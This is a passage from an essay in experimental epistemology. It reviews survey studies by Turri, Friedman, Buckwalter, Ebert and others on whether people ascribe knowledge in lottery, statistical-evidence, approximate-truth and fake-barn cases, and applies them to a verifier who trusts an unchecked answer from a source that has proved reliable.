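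Judgments about legal liability are different. Ebert and colleagues cite an older experiment in which 30 per cent of mock jurors held a defendant liable when purely statistical evidence made liability 80 per cent likely, and 63 per cent did when it made liability 99.9 per cent likely. This difference is another reason not to treat the Blue Bus case as evidence about knowledge.

People also judge lottery cases somewhat differently from other cases of statistical evidence. Turri and Friedman told 242 people about Abigail, who receives a ten-dollar bill. A statistician tells her that its serial number is 99.999999 per cent certain to lose that week's lottery or, in another version, not to be Barack Obama's mobile phone number. She correctly concludes that the number will lose or, in the other version, that it isn't Obama's. Half of those who read the lottery version said she knew this, compared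 with 63 per cent of those who read the telephone version.

Turri and Friedman suggest that people deny knowledge about lotteries partly out of habit, because they are used to saying "you never know" about them. That would explain the gap between 50 and 63 per cent, but not why the figure for the lottery version was so much higher than Ellen's 20 per cent. They admit that they can't fully explain that difference. In any case, a philosopher who argues from the lottery ticket to statistical evidence in general can't count on ordinary opinion to support that generalization.

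### A report backed by statistics

Ellen's position in the third version is the closest to the verifier's. She has a report about exactly what she wants to know, and she trusts it because reports of that kind are rarely wrong. Two thirds of people said she knew. They judged the Ellen who relied on the odds differently, though the figure was one in ten million in both versions. This suggests that people don't object to all reasoning from probabilities.

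This is encouraging for the verifier, but her case differs from Ellen's in several ways. Ellen remembers the newscaster's error rate, while the verifier has to infer her source's error rate from her checks. Ellen's chance of error is more than 30,000 times smaller than the verifier's 1 in 302. People also already trust newscasters, and nothing in Ellen's story suggests that this one might have guessed, whereas the verifier had no reason to trust her source before she tested it.

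Mentioning the error rate may have reduced support for Ellen. The drop from 80 to 66 per cent was not statistically significant, but the groups had only 41 and 62 people. Ebert and colleagues found a clearer drop when they asked about justified belief. In their first survey, with 269 usable participants, Harry hears on the news that his lottery numbers haven't come up. In the mixed version, the next programme mentions an announcer who once read out the wrong results, and a statistician puts the chance of such a mistake at one in a million.

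In the mixed version, 89 per cent of participants thought Harry was justified in believing that he had lost, compared with 96 per cent when he had only the news and 83 per cent when he had only the odds. Confidence fell much further. Among participants who thought him justified, 85 per cent were totally confident of this when he had only the news, but 52 per cent were when he also had the statistic. The story of an actual blunder, rather than the statistic, may have lowered their confidence. Participants weren't asked whether Harry knew he had lost in the mixed version, so the results can't confirm the 66 per cent for Ellen.

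The same survey bears on the suggestion that the verifier should claim only that answer 301 is very likely correct. When Harry had only the odds to go on, 94 per cent of respondents thought he was justified in believing that his ticket had very likely lost, and 83 per cent thought he was justified in believing that it had lost. Asking about "very likely lost" first made no detectable difference to their answers about "lost". It should have made them stricter if, as the philosopher Jonathan Sutton had proposed, people accept the stronger belief because they confuse it with the weaker one.

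### Evidence about one case and evidence about many

In *Is Probabilistic Evidence a Source of Knowledge?*, Friedman and Turri suggest that people dislike relying on odds because they distrust conclusions about one thing drawn from facts about a whole population. In one of their stories, Bob wonders whether his spider plant contains a certain chemical. In one version he tests the plant, and the test shows that it is 99 per cent likely to contain the chemical. In the other he reads in a book that spider plants are 99 per cent likely to contain it. Similar stories concern a plot of land, a beret and an ancient bowl. The conclusion is true in every version, and the table gives the share of people who said it was known.

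| Story | Evidence about this item | Evidence about items of its kind |
|---|---|---|
| Soil | 48% | 27% |
| Plant | 68% | 49% |
| Beret | 61% | 42% |
| Bowl | 46% | 52% |

The probability was the same in both versions of each story, but in three of the four stories, people were more willing to ascribe knowledge when the evidence was about the item itself. The verifier has both kinds of evidence, since her 300 checks are about the source's answers in general and answer 301 is about the compound she is interested in. People will see her as like Bob with his test if they think of the source as an instrument used to examine the question, and as like Bob with his book if they think of answer 301 as one more item from a good batch.

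The bowl case may be the best guide to what people would say about the verifier, because its evidence comes from other people. In the story, experts have found either that there is a 99 per cent chance that this bowl is Minoan, or that 99 per cent of very similar bowls are. Which finding the story used had no detectable effect on people's judgments. Friedman and Turri suspect that this is because the story doesn't explain how the experts reached their conclusion about this particular bowl. Similarly, the verifier doesn't know how the source reached answer 301.

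In most of these experiments, people were told that the belief was true. Turri (2016), in *Knowledge Attributions and Lottery Cases*, did not say whether it was. He asked 209 people to rate their agreement with statements about Janice on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint. Average agreement with "Janice knows that her lottery ticket is a loser" was 3.24 when she had learned that 99 per cent of all lottery tickets lose, and 4.62 when she had learned that her own numbers were 99 per cent likely to lose. People put the probability that her ticket would lose at about 98 per cent in both versions.

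People's answers about whether the claim was true and whether Janice should assert it best predicted whether they ascribed knowledge. In the version with the general statistic, average agreement with "It's true that Janice's lottery ticket is a loser" was only 3.58. Some people may therefore deny that a ticket holder knows because they don't accept that the ticket has lost, even though they call it 98 per cent likely. But that can't be the whole explanation, since people also denied knowledge to Lois and Ellen after reading that the tickets had lost. It would also give no reason to deny knowledge to Ada, because answer 301 is true by stipulation.

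### Falsehoods that people "knew"

Hazlett's argument that people can know falsehoods relies on remarks such as "Everyone knew stress caused ulcers." In *Factive Verbs and Protagonist Projection*, Buckwalter (2014) asked people to choose between two paraphrases of such remarks, "Everyone thought they knew" and "Everyone really did know". In another item, a biologist says she knows that a crab belongs to one species, but it turns out to belong to another.

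Buckwalter concludes from five such experiments that people who say "knew" of something false are describing how the situation looked to the people in it, not using the word literally. Linguists call this protagonist projection. The conclusion supports those who explain Hazlett's examples this way and hold that only truths can be known. The paraphrases can't show whether some speakers are exaggerating instead, because Buckwalter didn't include exaggeration among the options for the ulcer remark.

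Buckwalter and Turri later found a result that is harder to reconcile with factivity. In *Knowledge, Adequacy, and Approximate Truth*, 829 people read stories such as one about Drew, an engineer who needs the length of a foundation. He uses 9,905 inches, but the real length is 9,910. When he needed to be within 10 inches, people tended to agree slightly that he "knows the length of the foundation" (an average of 4.41 out of 7 across the stories). When he needed the exact figure, they tended to disagree (an average of 3.35). The averages for true answers were above 6.

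People who said Drew knew might have meant only that he thought he knew. In a second experiment, 405 people therefore read a story about the price of a ticket and chose between "knows" and "only thinks he knows". When Drew's wrong figure was close enough for his purpose, 62 per cent chose "knows", compared with 35 per cent when he needed the exact price.

This is evidence against a strict truth requirement in the ordinary use of "know", but the wording did not require participants to say that Drew knows *that the foundation is 9,905 inches long*, which is false. As with the length of the river, they may have credited him only with knowing roughly how long it is. Buckwalter and Turri recommend testing the more specific claim. They suggest that truth may be typical of knowledge without being necessary, as flying is typical of birds.

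### Real barns among fakes

Goldman expected most of us to deny that Henry, driving among barn façades, knows he sees a barn. David Colaço and colleagues put cases of this kind to members of the public in 2014. People were less inclined to ascribe knowledge than in ordinary cases, but they still generally did. Increasing the number of fakes didn't make them less willing. This counts against the natural thought that more façades weaken Henry's claim to know, at least as a description of what people think.

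Other experiments replace the barns with different examples. In one by John Turri, Wesley Buckwalter and Peter Blouw, a man called Darrel correctly identifies a squirrel in a park that similar-looking animals have recently entered. The look-alikes made no significant difference to whether people said he knew. But a large multinational replication in 2024, which used Darrel's story and two others like it, found that people were less likely to ascribe knowledge when the belief was true only by luck. So the fakes seem to matter somewhat, but not enough to support the unqualified claim that Henry doesn't know.

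In *Folk Knowledge Attributions and the Protagonist Projection Hypothesis*, Ziolkowski describes a wider pattern in which ordinary people ascribe knowledge in some Gettier-style cases where most philosophers deny it. These cases involve "authentic evidence", which Turri and Friedman explain as evidence that is genuinely informative about reality. Henry's view of a real barn seems to qualify, but a lucky guess doesn't. These results may therefore support ascribing knowledge to a verifier whose source answered question 301 competently but guesses elsewhere, though not to one whose source guessed that answer.

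Turri also reports experiments in which the vast majority of people ascribed knowledge to someone who was wrong 90 per cent of the time. In another experiment, people ascribed knowledge while agreeing that the person could easily have made a mistake. If ordinary judgments settled the matter, they would count against both Pritchard's safety condition and reliabilism, and it would be hard to say why the verifier's checks matter to knowledge at all. Anyone who uses people's judgments about Henry against Pritchard should be ready to accept their judgments in these other cases too.

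### What the answers can settle

The experiments test claims that everyone shares an intuition about a case. They largely support the claim about lotteries, although between 9 and 27 per cent of people given the plain lottery stories did not share the intuition. The results count against the claim about barns. They are also evidence about what "know" means in English, since it would be strange if most competent speakers regularly misapplied such a common word.

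These experiments don't show that the majority is right about knowledge. People can make the same mistake together, perhaps because a story prompts it, and some philosophers think their training makes their own judgments more reliable. Smith's theory implies that the odds alone can't justify believing a lottery ticket has lost. Most people in his survey disagreed, but he and his co-authors don't count that by itself as an objection. They do think a survey can undermine a psychological explanation of why people get it wrong, such as Sutton's.

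Small changes in a story can also change people's answers a lot. In one of Turri and Friedman's experiments, Ellen learned that the mafia had rigged the lottery, so that outsiders had only a one-in-ten-million chance of winning. In this version 14 per cent said she knew she had lost, compared with 27 per cent when the odds were ordinary. Ebert and colleagues found a modest effect in the other direction, with 24 per cent for the rigged lottery and 16 per cent for ordinary odds. When Friedman and Turri gave Ellen the same information in both versions and changed only her reason for thinking she had lost, 35 per cent said she knew if she relied on the rigging and 14 per cent if she relied on the odds.

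The order of questions may also affect people's judgments. Friedman and Turri showed each person only one story, because Jennifer Wright had found that earlier cases can affect judgments about later ones. Ebert and colleagues asked people about several lotteries in a row, starting some with the smallest and others with the largest, and found no significant effect of order. That may be because so few people ascribe knowledge in any lottery. Order could have a larger effect in a case that divides opinion, as the verifier's probably would.

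None of these experiments describes someone who checks 300 of a source's answers and then believes another without checking it. To test this case, researchers could tell every participant that the checks found no errors and that answer 301 is true, and vary only whether the source worked that answer out or guessed it. If participants ascribed knowledge equally often in both versions, they would be basing their judgments on the source's record. A third version, in which the source guesses on a few other questions but not on this one, would test whether those other guesses matter to participants.
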